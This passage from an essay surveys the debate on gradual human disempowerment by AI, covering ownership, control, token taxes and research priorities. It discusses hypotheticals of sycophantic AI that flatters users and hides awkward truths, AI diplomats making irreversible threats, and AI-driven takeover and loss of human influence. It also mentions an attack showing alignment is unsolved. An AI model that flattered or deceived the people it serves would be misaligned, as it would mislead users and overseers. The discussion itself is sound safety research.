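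Rob Wiblin raised the same objection when he interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The objection is that if people own all the AI systems, the profits belong to people. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods.

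Davidson found it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With truthful AI assistants, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to negotiate. He thought everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but that this was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

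Kulveit replied that ownership on paper may not amount to control. Officials still collect British taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. He also doubted that a few dozen people control large states and companies, since those in charge often serve the institution more than they direct it. AI systems working for a government would then be loyal to the institution. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed and James II overthrown before later monarchs gave way, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than gradual drift.

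One of the paper's co-authors argued that savings are a poor substitute for wages, because someone who loses their savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. They also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have since filed to sell shares to the public, which could remove that barrier, though many people have no savings to invest.

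Kulveit and Davidson disagree about more than the word "alignment". Kulveit said the argument still worked if aligned AI meant AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without serious blunders. Davidson said he would be much less worried with AI of that quality.

Davidson also tried a version of the argument in which researchers have solved alignment, and found it more convincing than he expected. In this version, companies could make truthful AI, but customers prefer systems that flatter them and defend their political side, and governments want systems that justify what they already do. Developers stop offering models that are truthful about awkward subjects, and eventually deceive themselves as well. When danger approaches, no trusted adviser warns of it. He still thought this unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people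 can check it and companies could keep honest models for their own use.

That version bears on Shulman's argument, which assumed that leaders would have honest advisers. It also makes the structural claim harder to separate from the generation claim, because the flattering models that customers choose are sycophantic and don't serve them well.

### What the newer replies add

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, calls this a "Phase 2" problem in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In his first phase, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and in the second they have to deal with a world in which they have succeeded. In a comment on the post, a co-author of the paper it discusses said the dispute depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant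 AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to make irreversible threats first, or refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. The co-author was not certain of the answer, and no such diplomats exist to observe.

*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams win because they are efficient, but the assistants shape their output in ways that don't reflect the human members' values, much important work could drift from human values even while people are still doing it. This would be an earlier and more observable form of disempowerment.

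*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. This is a reasonable challenge, because a society losing its ability to govern itself might also struggle to keep chip factories and power grids running. But the interruption could come too late to help, or could itself be a disaster.

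Sienicki and Sienicki consider people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose every realistic means of getting it back. Relying on AI doesn't by itself meet either condition. They also point out that any measure of human influence involves moral judgements about which kinds matter and whose interests count.

These conditions help with a disagreement about when to act. Davidson suggests leaving most of the work until later, since a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it starts, and people will have powerful AI to help them. Waiting is safe only while people can still restore their influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. It compares an AI-funded government with oil states such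 as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That is an exaggeration for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. Their citizens have limited political power but are not generally destitute, so they are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

### What should an extra researcher work on?

Critch thought that one more researcher worried about extinction would do more good by working on bargaining, cooperation and shared governance than on alignment, because technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want. He said he would change his mind if they stopped trying. He was not asking existing alignment researchers to quit. The technical fields he favoured included the study of systems in which many AI agents learn together, and computational social choice,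 which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Christiano replied that in Critch's story, companies worth trillions of dollars were trying and failing to make their systems do what they wanted. He thought intent alignment was the easiest area to make progress in, because he expected most of the burden of preserving human values to come from achieving it. He supported efforts to help existing people and institutions cooperate, but was sceptical of most of the technical research Critch recommended.

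Kosoy argued that people who had solved intent alignment could ask their AI systems to design cooperative AI, and that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw a small chance that others would do the same. Shulman agreed that smart aligned systems could do the technical work, but thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. Kosoy's objection applies to only part of Critch's agenda. Research on how AI systems should bargain could perhaps wait for better AI, but companies and governments can't put off deciding how fast to build it.

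The events of 2026 suggest that work on both coordination and alignment is needed. Executives called for a joint slowdown without agreeing on any limits, so researchers who could design a lawful and verifiable agreement would be useful. The attack on Hugging Face showed that developers had not solved intent alignment. Given Chen and colleagues' results on measurable failures, an extra alignment researcher may now add most by studying the failures that have no good test.

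Kulveit and colleagues proposed a third subject, measuring how much influence people still have. Possible indicators include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. These measurements could show whether Davidson's plan to wait is still safe.

Shah thought that, other things being equal, extra technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination. But he guessed that for any particular person, choosing the subject that interested them more would matter more than this difference, and Critch enthusiastically agreed.
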